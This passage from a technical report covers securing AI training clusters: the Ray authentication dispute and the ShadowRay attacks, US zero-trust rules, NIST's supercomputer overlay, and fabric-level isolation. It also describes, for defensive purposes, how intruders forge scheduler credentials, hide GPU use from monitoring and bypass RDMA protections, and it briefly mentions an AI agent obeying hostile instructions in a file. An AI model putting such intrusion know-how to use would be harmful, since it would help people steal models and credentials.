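This last argument has become weaker. Vetting covers people, but not the hundreds of software packages a training job may bring in, or an AI agent that works under a researcher's name and follows hostile instructions in a file. Many organisations also rent their clusters, and a tenant may know nothing about the others. All three arguments depend on the network being as private as the designers assumed, and Ray is an example of what can happen when it is not.

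### Ray

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs over many machines. AI companies use it to train, tune and run models. Users can submit jobs through Ray's web dashboard, which had no built-in authentication until late 2025. Without it, anyone who could reach the dashboard over the network could run code on the cluster.

In November 2023, security researchers published five reported flaws in Ray. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, fixed four. The fifth, listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2023-48022, was Ray's lack of authentication. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale argued that this was neither a vulnerability nor a bug. It reasoned that Ray is designed to run arbitrary code on other machines, so anyone who can send it requests can already run code without exploiting a flaw. The security boundary therefore had to lie outside the cluster, and operators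 had to keep untrusted machines away from it. Anyscale had considered adding authentication but feared that users would rely on "the facade of security" and neglect to isolate their clusters. It acknowledged that others might reasonably disagree, and promised to add authentication later as an extra layer.

The argument is consistent and fits a supercomputer with vetted users fairly well. But it depends on operators isolating their clusters, which many did not do.

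#### ShadowRay

In March 2024 Oligo Security reported that attackers were exploiting the disputed flaw, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. Oligo had found hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many nodes. The earliest evidence of exploitation dated from 5 September 2023, almost three months before the flaw became public. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors affected.

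Most of the clusters Oligo identified had cryptocurrency miners or remote-control programs on them. Oligo found that intruders could also reach database passwords, private SSH keys, and access tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face and Stripe accounts. Many clusters ran with root privileges, and some gave access to the owner's cloud account. Oligo warned that intruders could steal models or tamper with them during training, although its report has much clearer evidence of mining and stolen credentials than of damage to any particular model. It estimated that the machines and computing power that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars, a figure that does not measure the victims' losses.

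The way people installed Ray was partly to blame. Oligo found that common deployment templates made the dashboard listen on every network interface, which could expose it to the internet without the user's knowledge. The dispute over the flaw added to the problem because many security scanners ignore disputed entries. In early 2024, Oligo found no record of the flaw in OSV, Google's database of open-source flaws. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) now lists a severity of 9.8 out of 10 alongside Anyscale's objection.

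eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability* quotes Neil Carpenter of the security firm Orca Security, who proposed a middle course: a service without authentication could at least block connections from outside its immediate network by default. This would have met Anyscale's main objection, because it enforces the isolation that Anyscale asked for and does not suggest that users can do without it.

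*ShadowRay 2.0*, a later report from Oligo (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), describes a second campaign, in which new attackers exploited the same flaw, possibly since September 2024. They used Ray's own scheduling functions to spread their software to every node of a cluster. They limited themselves to about 60 per cent of the processors and hid their GPU use from Ray's monitoring. After GitLab removed their account on 5 November 2025, they moved to GitHub within days.

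By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first report. Lumelsky and Elbaz confirmed only a portion of these as vulnerable or compromised, and some were honeypots, decoys researchers set up to attract attackers. Oligo also sells protection against this kind of attack. Even so, many operators had evidently ignored or never seen the warning to keep Ray on a private network.

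These campaigns are strong evidence that a written warning is not enough to ensure that clusters are isolated. They are weaker evidence about well-run training clusters, because the attackers got in through dashboards exposed to the internet, and following Anyscale's advice would have kept them out.

#### What Anyscale changed

Anyscale added authentication in Ray 2.52.0. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) describes a single token for the cluster, a secret string that an operator sets when the cluster starts. Every part of Ray sends the token with its requests and rejects requests without it. The check covers the dashboard and Ray's internal traffic, except for some communication within a single node.

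Saglam described the feature as "opt-out", but it was off by default at first. Arawa's *CVE-2025-34351* reproduces a report that treated this default as a flaw in itself. The CVE programme withdrew the report because the default was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model. A vendor can therefore keep its trust assumptions off the list of flaws that its customers check by documenting them.

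Ray has since begun to turn on token authentication by default. According to its authentication guide, version 2.59 did so for clusters that a program starts on its own machine, and version 2.61 will do so for all clusters. With 2.61, according to Ray's updated instructions, a cluster will refuse to start without a token unless the operator explicitly disables authentication.

This fixes the vulnerability that ShadowRay exploited, provided that operators upgrade and leave the setting unchanged. It does much less against an intruder who is already inside. All nodes and users of a Ray cluster share one token, which never expires. By default, Ray stores the token unencrypted and sends it over the network in readable form. Ray has gone from no check to a check like MUNGE's, where a single secret gives a machine access to everything.

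Ray's general guidance, *Security*, still requires operators to enforce isolation outside the cluster and presents the token as an addition to a controlled network. Ray does not separate jobs within a cluster or control what individual developers may do there, so the guidance recommends separate clusters for workloads that need isolation from one another.

#### A way in through the browser

Keeping Ray on a private network may not be enough to protect it. On 17 August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that attackers were exploiting a different flaw, CVE-2025-62593, and gave federal agencies three days to fix it or stop using Ray. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* explains that an attacker could reach Ray through an ordinary web browser, without direct access to its network.

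The victim is typically a developer who runs Ray on her own machine and visits a malicious website. The website uses her browser to send commands to Ray, which the browser can reach because both run on the same machine. According to SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026), the flaw also allowed attacks on other Ray installations near her on the network. Ray was meant to block browsers by checking how each program identified itself, but this check did not stop Firefox or Safari.

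Version 2.52.0 fixed the flaw, so the victims were running software at least nine months out of date. A firewall around the developer's network would not have helped, because the request came from inside that network. Anyscale's rule to keep untrusted machines away from Ray is sufficient only if trusted machines send nothing their owners didn't intend.

### One hostile node

Suppose a cluster has common default settings. It uses Slurm with MUNGE, NFS for home directories and Lustre without Kerberos for checkpoints. Users have SSH keys without passphrases. Training jobs run PyTorch over an InfiniBand fabric that all jobs share, and one team prepares data on a Ray cluster without a token. An intruder now gains root on a single node running part of one researcher's job.

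The intruder can act as any user towards the scheduler and the file servers, log in to other nodes with keys from the home directories, and run code in other people's PyTorch and Ray jobs. None of this requires a second software flaw or a stolen password. One change at each layer would take most of it away:

| Layer | Change | What the intruder still has |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Give each node its own key, valid only for that node and its current jobs | This node's part of the researcher's job |
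| NFS and Lustre | Require a Kerberos ticket for each user | Files of users whose tickets are on this node |
| SSH | Refuse logins that come from compute nodes | Any copied keys that work outside the cluster |
| MPI, NCCL and PyTorch | Let only nodes of the same job connect to its ranks | The job's own weights and gradients |
| RDMA | Tie each memory key to one connection | Memory that other ranks opened to this node |
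| Ray | Give each job a separate Ray cluster, with its own token and network | Everything in a Ray cluster that includes this node |

The changes differ greatly in difficulty. An administrator can block SSH between compute nodes in an afternoon, since Slurm can start processes on other nodes without it. Setting up Kerberos takes longer because of ticket renewal. Separating the jobs' traffic means enforcing rules in the network itself, and the main candidates for this are DPUs and InfiniBand partition keys. Tying memory keys to connections may require changes to the communication library. The scheduler is the hardest to change because both of Slurm's authentication methods depend on a shared key, and no setting replaces it with a separate key for each node.

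How much the changes achieve depends on how the cluster is used. On a university machine with hundreds of small jobs, they would limit an intruder to one researcher's work instead of everyone's. But Solar Open was trained on 60 of its cluster's 63 nodes, and an intruder on one of those 60 would still receive the model's weights, because the node is a legitimate member of the job. The changes would still protect earlier models, other teams' data and the scheduler.

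## How United States zero-trust rules apply to government supercomputers

Government supercomputers run much of the software just described. Their owners have been instructed since 2021 to adopt zero trust, but the instructions deal mostly with staff accounts, devices and web applications. NIST did not publish its guide to adapting standard security controls to supercomputers until May 2026.

### The orders and whom they bind

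In May 2021, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028, which required the heads of federal agencies to plan a move to zero trust. In January 2022, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-22-09, which gave civilian agencies until the end of September 2024 to meet specific goals. Staff were to use centrally managed accounts with a second login factor that a fake website cannot capture. Agencies were to keep a complete inventory of their devices, begin dividing their networks into isolated parts, test every application as if it faced the internet, and log access to sensitive data.

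These goals suit login nodes and web portals. M-22-09 calls for encrypting all traffic as soon as practicable, but its near-term goal covers only web traffic and DNS lookups. A centre could meet that goal without encrypting any of the gradient exchanges inside its cluster.

Computers that handle classified information, or that military and intelligence work depends on, are "national security systems" and fall under separate rules. A January 2022 presidential memorandum, NSM-8, requires protection at least as strong as the 2021 order requires for other government systems. National security systems include the classified supercomputers that simulate nuclear weapons.

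The Defense Department set its own deadline of 30 September 2027, the end of fiscal year 2027, for its components to reach a "target level" of zero trust. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Eyes Next Step in Zero Trust Implementation* (2023), Randy Resnick, who ran the department's zero trust office, defined that level as "being able to stop the adversary", though in practice the department works from a long list of activities. The military services could add zero trust to their existing infrastructure, use a commercial cloud or build a private one, but only the first option is realistic for a supercomputer that is already installed.

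Contractors run nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories, which complicates how federal rules reach them. Federal information-security law covers systems that a contractor operates on an agency's behalf, but the detailed requirements reach a laboratory through department orders and its own contract. Over 90 per cent of the department's funding goes to contractors, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025). An outside audit for the same office, *The Department of Energy's Cybersecurity and Information Technology Governance Program* (2026), found outdated terms for both prime contractors and subcontractors. The auditors recommended that the department write the newest federal requirements into contracts sooner, and the department agreed.

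MeriTalk reports that officials told the inspector general they often lacked funding for cybersecurity requirements, and that it was unclear where the sites' authority ended and that of the department's chief information officer began.

One result is a long delay before laboratories follow new federal rules. NIST published the fifth revision of *Security and Privacy Controls* (SP 800-53), its catalogue of security requirements for federal systems, in September 2020 and withdrew the fourth a year later. Yet the DOE Office of Inspector General, in *The Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2025), found that 82 of 101 systems at four sites still used the fourth. The supercomputer overlay modifies the fifth revision, so a site still on the fourth has to update before it can use the overlay properly.

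| Who runs the machine | Zero-trust duty | Standing of NIST's overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian agency | M-22-09 | Guidance for the agency to apply |
| Contractor-run Energy laboratory, unclassified work | M-22-09, by way of department orders and the contract | Guidance that arrives by the same route |
| Any agency, national security system | The separate track under NSM-8 | No force unless the responsible officials approve it |
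| Defense Department centre | Target level by 30 September 2027 | No force on national security systems without approval |
| Private AI company | None under these rules | Voluntary |

These documents therefore impose no requirements on a company that trains models on its own cluster for its own customers, although a government contract could include similar terms.

The basic obligations remain in force after a change of president. An executive order of June 2025 revised parts of federal cybersecurity policy but did not revoke the 2021 order. *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance as They Refine Zero Trust* (2026), a November report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, still measured agencies against OMB's guidance. The defence deadline also remains in force. *USMC's Jeffrey Hurley Targets FY 2027 Zero Trust Mandate* (Host, 2026) describes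 a Marine Corps official working towards it in August. In *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks ahead of 2027 zero trust* (Bernstein, 2026), published in December after a reported breach of the Air Force's Cloud One platform, experts say that zero trust keeps changing and has no end state.

Agencies across the government told GAO that limited staffing was one reason they fell short on zero trust. The Energy Department lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025, according to its Office of Inspector General.

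### How the supercomputer overlay works

An overlay explains how to apply a standard set of controls to one kind of system. NIST's overlay for supercomputers, SP 800-234, starts from the moderate baseline, a selection of 287 controls from SP 800-53 for systems whose compromise would do serious but not catastrophic harm. The May 2025 draft adds a limit on concurrent sessions, bringing the total to 288. It comments on 60 of these controls and leaves the rest unchanged. The final version, by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), also tailors 60 controls from the moderate baseline. The detailed provisions and quotations below come from the draft, and NIST may have changed their wording in the final version.

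NIST staff wrote the draft with people from Los Alamos, Sandia, Argonne and Lawrence Livermore, NASA, the Defense Department's supercomputing programme and several universities. These writers know the machines, so the draft is good evidence of what operators consider workable. It is weaker evidence of what would be secure enough, since many of these institutions would have to follow any stricter rule.

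Many of the comments cover matters that have little to do with zero trust, such as backup power, water damage and the cost of a second site. Others tighten security in ways that apply directly to AI work. For example, a centre should clear a GPU's memory between users so that one team can't read another's weights.

One of the 228 controls without comments requires an organisation to identify and authenticate devices before they connect, but lets the organisation specify which ones. Another requires it to protect the authenticity of network sessions. It is hard to see how a centre can meet this second requirement on a fabric whose RDMA packets carry no proof of who sent them, and the draft gives no advice on it.

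NIST presents the overlay as a starting point that operators can tailor further. According to the draft, a supercomputer with several tenants may need its own overlay. Owners can also choose the baseline, and an owner that believes the theft of its model weights would be catastrophic has reason to start from the high baseline, which contains more controls.

### Logging in once

In a discussion note in the draft, NIST observes that operators often tailor the re-authentication control and that the time to re-authenticate "is often set to infinity". They do this because connections within and between zones are long-lived, and requiring a new login could interrupt a debugging session or stop a job.

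The advice on re-authentication differs by zone. Under the draft, administrators should re-authenticate normally in the management zone, and administrators of storage servers must re-authenticate too. For login and compute nodes, operators need only consider re-authentication carefully.

Elsewhere the draft weakens the case for unlimited sessions. It distinguishes a researcher's login session from the programs she started in it, and recommends tools such as tmux, which keep a program running after its user disconnects. A centre can then log out an idle researcher without stopping her programs. Users with running jobs should keep their access to the compute nodes until those jobs end. A job that runs for three weeks may therefore need an unlimited session, but the person who submitted it would need one much less often.

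Everyone should need a second authentication factor to enter the system. After that, connections between nodes do not need one as long as the user keeps the same identity. Changing identity inside the system should require a second factor again, and a centre may also ask for one at the boundary between zones.

The condition about identity is sensible, since an intruder who takes over one account usually wants a more powerful one. It works when someone switches accounts through a program that requires the second factor. But an intruder with root access can use the cluster's MUNGE key to forge another user's credential without needing a second factor.

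### Connections between a job's nodes

Another control requires organisations to authorise the connections inside a system. Here the draft treats the whole supercomputer, including all four zones, as one component. Jobs may connect "authorized processes" on different nodes, and a centre may classify these connections as authorised internal connections if they stay in the computing zone.

This approves a whole class of connections in advance, which avoids waiting for a decision on each write. A centre could enforce the approval by checking job identities whenever two ranks connect, but the draft does not call for this check. If a centre runs PyTorch with its usual settings on a shared fabric, a process from another user's job can also connect, and nothing verifies that it is authorised.

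The draft's encryption requirements for connections from outside the system are ordinary. For traffic inside it, NIST acknowledges that encryption "may not be practical at this time" and suggests private networks with no outside route as an alternative for MPI jobs. It adds that better hardware and software may later make internal encryption feasible.

### Beside the tenets of SP 800-207

The draft never uses the term "zero trust" and cites neither SP 800-207 nor M-22-09. The text below therefore compares two sets of guidance that NIST wrote for different purposes.

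| Tenet of SP 800-207 | Draft overlay | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Secure all communication, wherever it runs | Internal traffic may go unencrypted on a private network | Conflicts wherever encryption is available |
| 3. Grant access to one resource for one session | Users may reach only the compute nodes that the scheduler assigned them | Applies the tenet |
| 3. The same | Storage should need no further authorisation after entry to the system | Conflicts, if taken literally |
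| 5. Monitor the condition of all machines | Scanning one of many identical nodes may be enough | Falls short: the sample may miss a node that an intruder has altered |
| 6. Authenticate and authorise before access and throughout it | Second factor at entry; re-authentication often never | Applies before access, weak afterwards |
| 7. Collect information and use it to improve the policy | Compute nodes and storage have the lowest priority for logging | Falls short where the weights are |

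The NIST draft's line on storage, "No additional authorization should be required once a user acquires initial access," is the hardest to defend. It probably means that users should not have to log in a second time to open a file. Taken literally, it would give a researcher every file on the system. NIST can hardly mean that, because the same draft describes users reaching storage through a file system, which normally has permissions, and warns that privileges in one zone may not carry over automatically to another. Even on the narrower reading, the file server would rely on whatever the compute node reports about the user, which is the weakness of NFS and Lustre in their default modes.

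Otherwise the draft mostly avoids contradicting SP 800-207 outright, because SP 800-207 leaves so much open to interpretation. Each organisation decides how often to repeat a check, and under the second tenet, communication should be as secure as the available technology allows. An operator can therefore argue that a three-week job justifies a three-week session, and that unencrypted traffic is acceptable because the fabric offers no encryption.

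But this argument fits poorly with the Defense Department's description of zero trust. The department's reference architecture, quoted in a 2023 conference outline by Indiviglio and colleagues, replaces "verify once at the perimeter" with repeated checks of every user, machine, program and transaction. A supercomputer that requires a second factor at the login node, never re-authenticates users, and lets compute nodes connect freely to each other verifies once at the perimeter. The draft permits this design as well as stricter ones, so following the overlay to the letter does not show that a centre has zero trust.

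Defence centres may face the conflict most directly. GovCIO Media & Research reported that the Defense Department was preparing its own zero-trust overlay for the same NIST catalogue in 2023. An operator who applies both documents has to reconcile the additional checks in one with the exemptions in the other.

### Compensating controls

An organisation that cannot practically apply a required safeguard may use a different one, called a compensating control. Under NIST's general rules, this control should give comparable protection. The organisation has to explain its choice and accept any remaining risk.

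The draft relies on this approach where office rules would stop a job. It suggests replacing re-authentication with a screen lock on the researcher's computer. The lock stops a passer-by from using an unattended computer, which is one of the risks re-authentication addresses, but it doesn't stop a thief who has taken over the session remotely or an intruder already on a node.

The private network has a similar gap. If all jobs share it, it protects a job's gradients and weights only from attackers outside the cluster. Encryption with separate keys for each job would also let ranks reject forged packets from nodes that belong to other jobs. Dividing the network by job would bring its protection closer to that of encryption. The draft recommends technologies that isolate users and suggests that centres consider separating programs and projects from one another, but it doesn't make either a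 condition for leaving traffic unencrypted.

Using a private network instead of encryption loses no protection against an intruder on one of the job's own nodes, because those nodes receive readable weights anyway.

Reducing logging also trades security for performance. Thousands of nodes may record the same event, and the volume can slow the machine, so the draft allows centres to drop duplicates and log less where the risk is tolerable. It gives logging in the management zone the highest priority and warns that cutting records of privileged actions may be riskier than cutting others. These priorities would help catch a malicious administrator, but they would help much less with an intruder who gets root on a compute node and copies weights from memory, unless the centre also keeps good records of data leaving the cluster.

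A justification based on what hardware can do also goes out of date. A centre that accepted unencrypted traffic in 2025 should reconsider that decision when it buys its next network fabric, since encryption may add little overhead by then.

### What laboratories and defence centres have done

Public evidence on adoption consists largely of plans, discussion outlines and audits of whole sites. Very little of it describes a particular supercomputer.

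The conference sessions have mainly raised questions. At the 2023 session, federal technology officials, including one from the Energy Department, and supercomputing specialists discussed what the mandates would require. A second session followed in 2024. By November 2025, Indiviglio and colleagues called zero trust "a pressing reality" for supercomputing in their outline. They still asked how to manage identities for jobs and containers across thousands of short-lived nodes, how to control access to petabytes of shared data without breaking scientific workflows, and how to bring in old instruments that lack modern security features. The organisers promised lessons from leading institutions but did not name any in the outline.

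*HPC STX Outbrief* (Lee, 2025) is more encouraging. It reports on the September 2025 HPC Security Technical Exchange, a meeting of about 60 people from some 15 organisations who secure government supercomputers. It says that zero trust was "moving from theory to pilots" and that security officials no longer considered supercomputers out of scope. Lee works for the security company ShorePoint and co-wrote the overlay, so he is well placed to know. However, his slides do not identify any site with a pilot, describe a pilot's design or report results.

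They do describe one pattern in some detail. Users log in to a landing area and submit jobs to a more strictly protected set of compute nodes, but cannot open interactive sessions on those nodes. The stricter area is for data that some of the machine's users lack formal approval to see. Blocking interactive sessions removes a common route for intruders, who could no longer use a stolen login to type commands on a compute node, although malicious code in a submitted job would still run there.

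The attendees' requests to vendors indicate what was holding them back. They wanted schedulers and file systems that fully support SELinux, a Linux feature that limits what each program may do even when it runs as root. They also wanted fabrics that can safely carry several tenants' traffic, and government-approved encryption that works with supercomputer jobs. Lee saw a trend towards encrypting traffic in hardware, the development NIST was waiting for in its draft. Centres do not have to wait for all of this, since at least one federally funded research centre already separates its users' processes, files and network traffic on its supercomputers.

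Audits give firmer evidence, but they cover whole sites or departments. The DOE Office of Inspector General scored six Energy Department sites on a five-level scale, where level four counts as effective. Five sites reached that level for strong second factors on administrators' accounts, and four did for ordinary users' accounts. None reached it for managing administrators' privileges or preventing the removal of data.

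These scores cover fiscal year 2024 and the sites' general computing, so a laboratory's supercomputer may be better or worse. Still, they are the clearest documented progress on a zero-trust goal at the department. Designs that depend on a strong login have a weakness, because at some sites someone who gets past the login may meet few further obstacles. Testers found overly permissive firewall rules at four locations, including 66 at a single site, and at another location they found file shares that let anonymous users into directories of sensitive information.

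The department told its inspector general that it was adopting zero trust principles across the enterprise, and that it would keep focusing on multifactor authentication, encryption, device monitoring and logging until it complied. Its later record is mixed at best. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses Identified With the Department of Energy's Unclassified Cybersecurity Program* (2026) lists 33 findings for fiscal year 2025, 13 of them repeated from earlier years. It attributes the access-control problems partly to managers who did not respond to changes in risk.

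Bracken (2026), in *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*, reports that only five of 22 civilian agencies satisfied all the guidance GAO examined. GAO assessed the agencies' plans, so an agency could score well with a thorough plan and little deployment, or badly with working safeguards and poor paperwork. The five, none of which is known for supercomputing, were the departments of Labor, Transportation and Veterans Affairs, the General Services Administration and the Social Security Administration.

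Agencies with large machines did less well. NASA only partly met the requirements for a plan. The Commerce Department, which oversees NIST and the weather service's supercomputers, received four recommendations, including one to document how mature zero trust was on its most important systems.

The Energy Department received one recommendation, which was to fully identify the actors in its computing environment. SP 800-207 makes this an early step in any migration, because a policy engine cannot evaluate a request from an actor it has no record of. The actors in an office are mostly employees, but on a supercomputer they also include service accounts, automated workflows and thousands of jobs that act in a researcher's name after she has logged out.

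## Where access decisions can be made and enforced in a cluster

On a training cluster, the software that decides whether two nodes may communicate often runs on a different machine from whatever enforces the decision. The decision can also be made long before the traffic it applies to. For example, Slurm might assign 2,048 nodes to a job, and a network card in one of those nodes might apply that decision to a write three weeks later.

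NIST's split between control plane and data plane also applies to a cluster. Commands that install or remove a rule travel over the management network, which is the control plane, while gradients and weights travel over the fabric, which is the data plane. This separation keeps rule updates from delaying collective operations. It also lets a node exchange gradients without being able to change the rules, unless root on the node can edit the rules that apply to it.

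### How many decisions a job needs

A job on 2,048 nodes with eight GPUs each runs as 16,384 ranks. A group of n members contains n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, which gives

2,048 × 2,047 / 2 = 2,096,128 pairs of nodes

16,384 × 16,383 / 2 = 134,209,536 pairs of ranks.

Suppose a central policy service can answer 100,000 requests per second. If every rank connected to every other, one check per connection would delay startup by about 22 minutes, which is slow but tolerable for a run of several weeks. Most jobs need far fewer connections. A single ring has 16,384, which the service could check in a sixth of a second.

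Checking each message centrally is not feasible. In one AllReduce on that ring, each rank makes 2 × 16,383 = 32,766 writes, so the whole job makes about 537 million. The service would need an hour and a half to approve them. A tree cuts the total to about 32,766 transfers, which the service could approve in a third of a second. But a training iteration includes hundreds of collective calls, and approving the transfers for 300 of them would add 98 seconds per iteration.

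Using one rule per job takes less work than either. The scheduler already has the list of nodes, so it can assign the job a number and have each node's network card accept only traffic carrying that number. This takes 2,048 updates instead of two million rules for separate pairs, but it lets every node in the job reach every other, including nodes it never needs to contact.

Checking each message is more realistic when the check happens locally. *SADRA* (Rasifard, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2026) describes network cards that do this without waiting for a central service, for servers that borrow memory from separate memory nodes. The card in the requesting server checks that the process behind a request has permission for that region of memory. The card in the memory node then checks its own records to confirm that the permission is still valid.

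The prototype carried 89.5 gigabits per second, compared with 90 to 91 without the checks, and handled up to 1.42 million checked requests per second. The workload was a recommendation model answering requests, so these results don't show how much the checks would slow collective operations on a 400-gigabit fabric.

### Six places to enforce a rule

A login gateway, such as the one in front of Isambard-AI, has the best information about the user: her account, her second factor and perhaps the state of her laptop. But once she submits a job, its traffic doesn't pass through the gateway.

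The scheduler records who owns each job and which nodes it may use. It can refuse to start a job or prevent two users from sharing a node. While the job runs, a separate mechanism has to stop its processes from contacting other nodes.

The node's operating system has the most detailed information, because it can match a connection or an open file to a process and a user. It can also refuse to set up an RDMA endpoint (the set of queues through which a program uses the network card), but it cannot check the individual writes that follow, because they bypass the kernel.

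A DPU can inspect packets outside the host's operating system, but only if the packets pass through the DPU. *SkimROOT* (2025), a paper on filtering physics data, describes two modes of NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU. The DPU either handles all traffic to and from the host or acts as a separate small server that the host's traffic bypasses. If a cluster's DPUs all run in the second mode, they can't enforce access decisions on host traffic, even if every node has one.

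Switches can separate groups of nodes, and storage servers can protect individual files and directories. A key management service can also act as an enforcement point for stored weights.

| Place | Information available | What it can block | Cost | If an intruder has root on a compute node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login gateway | Person, second factor, device | One person's session | A few seconds at login | Still works, but the node's traffic doesn't pass through it |
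| Scheduler | User, job, list of nodes | One job, or one user's access to a node | Some idle capacity if users don't share nodes | Still works if the node can't forge other users' credentials |
| Node operating system | Process, user, file, new connection | One process, file or connection | Slower connection set-up, with little effect on later data | Fails on that node |
| DPU | Addresses and tags on packets | One traffic flow, node or tenant | Extra hardware and power, limited space for rules | Still works if traffic can't bypass its rules and the host can't manage it |
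| Switch and fabric manager | Port, partition or network number | Traffic between groups of nodes | Little delay, plus a service to assign numbers | Still separates groups if the node can't change its own membership |
| Storage server | File, requesting node, claimed user | One file or directory | A permission check when a program opens a file | Still works, but may accept a false user ID |

A DPU could correct the weakness in the last row. Newburn (2023) proposed giving storage credentials to the DPU instead of the compute node, in the slides *Zero trust ingredients for a modern data center*. The scheduler would give the DPU a list of which user has which node, and the DPU would use it to authorise requests to the file server. Someone with root on the node could then no longer pose as a user whose job runs elsewhere. Newburn works for NVIDIA, and the slides present the design without measurements.

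NVLink needs its own controls because its GPU-to-GPU traffic bypasses the DPU and the fabric's switches. NVIDIA's *Network Isolation*, part of the manual for its provisioning software, lists a separate mechanism for each network: DPU rules for Ethernet, partition keys for InfiniBand, and NVLink partitions that reserve a group of linked GPUs for one tenant.

### Partition keys and virtual networks

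In an InfiniBand fabric, software called the subnet manager sets the routes and assigns each node's port to one or more partitions. Every partition has a number, called the partition key, and nodes can communicate only if they share a key.

Full members of a partition can reach every other member, while limited members can reach only full members. An operator could make a file server a full member and all the compute nodes limited members, so that each node can reach the server but not the other nodes. The ranks of a training job have to reach one another, so their nodes need full membership in a partition for that job.

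NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* states that network cards and switches enforce InfiniBand's keys in hardware, and that "even root access on a compromised server can't override them." This is plausible for partition keys, since the subnet manager sets them from another machine. But the statement also covers the keys that guard memory, and for those it is too reassuring. An attacker with root access may be unable to turn off the hardware check but might still pass it by guessing a key, a weakness that *A Double-Edged Sword* reported in 2019, two years before *ReDMArk*.

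*NeVerMore* (2022) found another way around the protection: any user of a node could insert forged packets into other programs' connections on the same network card. Specialists had thought this impossible on native InfiniBand. Both findings concern older cards, but they still show the value and limits of giving each job its own partition. A partition keeps attackers in other jobs away, but it doesn't identify the process that sent a packet, and partition keys don't encrypt anything.

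HPE's Slingshot fabric uses virtual network numbers in much the same way. Friese, Eleliemy and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the HPC-Cloud Convergence Gap*, built a system that gives each Kubernetes job its own number:

1. The user adds one line to the job description to request access to the fabric.
2. A central service reserves an unused number for the job.
3. As each of the job's containers starts, a privileged program tells the network card's driver that this container may use the number.
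4. When a program in the container opens an RDMA endpoint, the driver checks which container it is in.
5. From then on the network card tags the program's packets, and the switches deliver them only within the same virtual network.

The driver checks identity only in step 4. In tests on two nodes, the effect on traffic stayed within 1 per cent, about the same as normal variation between runs. The median wait for a job to start rose by 3.5 per cent when jobs arrived gradually and by 1.6 per cent when 500 arrived at once.

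Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, rebuilt the system on Isambard-AI. Small messages took about 3.11 microseconds with or without the isolation. They took 2.22 microseconds without Kubernetes, so the extra latency came from Kubernetes rather than the access control. The team also gave a third container the network number and service ID of two others and tried to listen in, but the driver detected that the request came from the wrong container and the attempt failed.

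The Isambard-AI team also found weaknesses. Finished workflows kept their numbers until someone deleted them, so the supply gradually ran out and the team had to set an automatic expiry. Jobs that used the fabric also ran with broad privileges on the node, which Watson and colleagues say undermines the isolation. These privileges matter because root on the node can configure the driver that performs the check. The listening test involved a hostile container, which is easier to defend against than an intruder with root. Both papers have some authors employed by HPE, which makes Slingshot.

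### The firewall at MIT Lincoln Laboratory

MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, runs supercomputers for users from many projects. Two of its engineers argue in *HPC Security* (Reuther and Prout, 2024) that supercomputers need zero trust on the inside, but that it is "very different" from the enterprise kind. Office security products can use a lot of processor time as long as people don't notice a delay. Supercomputing centres keep getting waivers from rules requiring these products, so vendors have little reason to adapt the products for supercomputers.

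The laboratory concluded that it couldn't leave security to the programs either. Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024) point out in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* that nearly every supercomputer user writes code, but most aren't software specialists, and the first versions of their programs have bugs and no security features. The laboratory therefore separates users at the system level. Its most distinctive tool is a firewall that compares the users at both ends of a connection.

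When a program on node A tries to connect to a program on node B, the following happens:

1. The kernel on node B puts the first packet in a queue.
2. A program on node B called netid takes the packet and requests the identity of the user at each end.
3. A service called ident2 on each node finds the process behind the connection and returns its user and groups.
4. If both processes belong to the same user, netid allows the connection. It also does so if the connecting user belongs to the listening program's primary group. Otherwise it drops the packet and sends back an error.
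5. The kernel records an approved connection and lets its later packets through without another query.

By default, a researcher's programs accept connections only from her own programs. To work with colleagues, she can start a program under an approved project group. System services are exempt. In NIST's terms, netid is the policy decision point and the kernel's packet filter is the enforcement point. Both run on the receiving node, so all of a large job's nodes share the work of approving its connections.

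Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing HPC Security with a User-Based Firewall*, measured how much the firewall slowed traffic on 10-gigabit Ethernet. It did not perceptibly slow large transfers, because it checks only the first packet of each connection. A second test, which opened thousands of connections and sent one byte over each, took about 90 per cent longer with the firewall. Telling ident2 in advance which process owned each connection reduced the slowdown to about 35 per cent. With eight or more threads opening connections at once, the slowdown rose sharply and the advance notice no longer helped. A training job resembles the second test only briefly, when it opens its connections at the start, and then mostly makes large transfers like those in the first.

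The firewall would close one of the largest gaps in PyTorch by stopping other users' processes from connecting to the distributed package and running code. It also covers most RDMA traffic indirectly, since programs usually exchange their RDMA details over an ordinary connection first.

Other measures support the firewall. The scheduler never places two users' jobs on the same compute node, and users can open SSH sessions only on nodes where they have a job running. Changes to the kernel prevent users from sharing files outside approved groups. The centre clears GPU memory after each job. Users can't list one another's processes. This setting protected the laboratory from a Slurm flaw before the flaw was announced. A web portal applies the firewall's rules to notebooks and other pages that run on compute nodes.

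The firewall has several limits:

- Programs can set up RDMA through InfiniBand's own connection manager, which the firewall doesn't cover.
- It handles UDP, a protocol without lasting connections, less reliably than TCP. A program may send a message and exit before ident2 can identify it.
- It compares users, so it doesn't separate two jobs of the same user. If a company runs all its training under one service account, the firewall will allow every connection between those jobs.
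- It relies on each node to report its users truthfully. An intruder with root on node A can make ident2 return any name, and node B will accept it.

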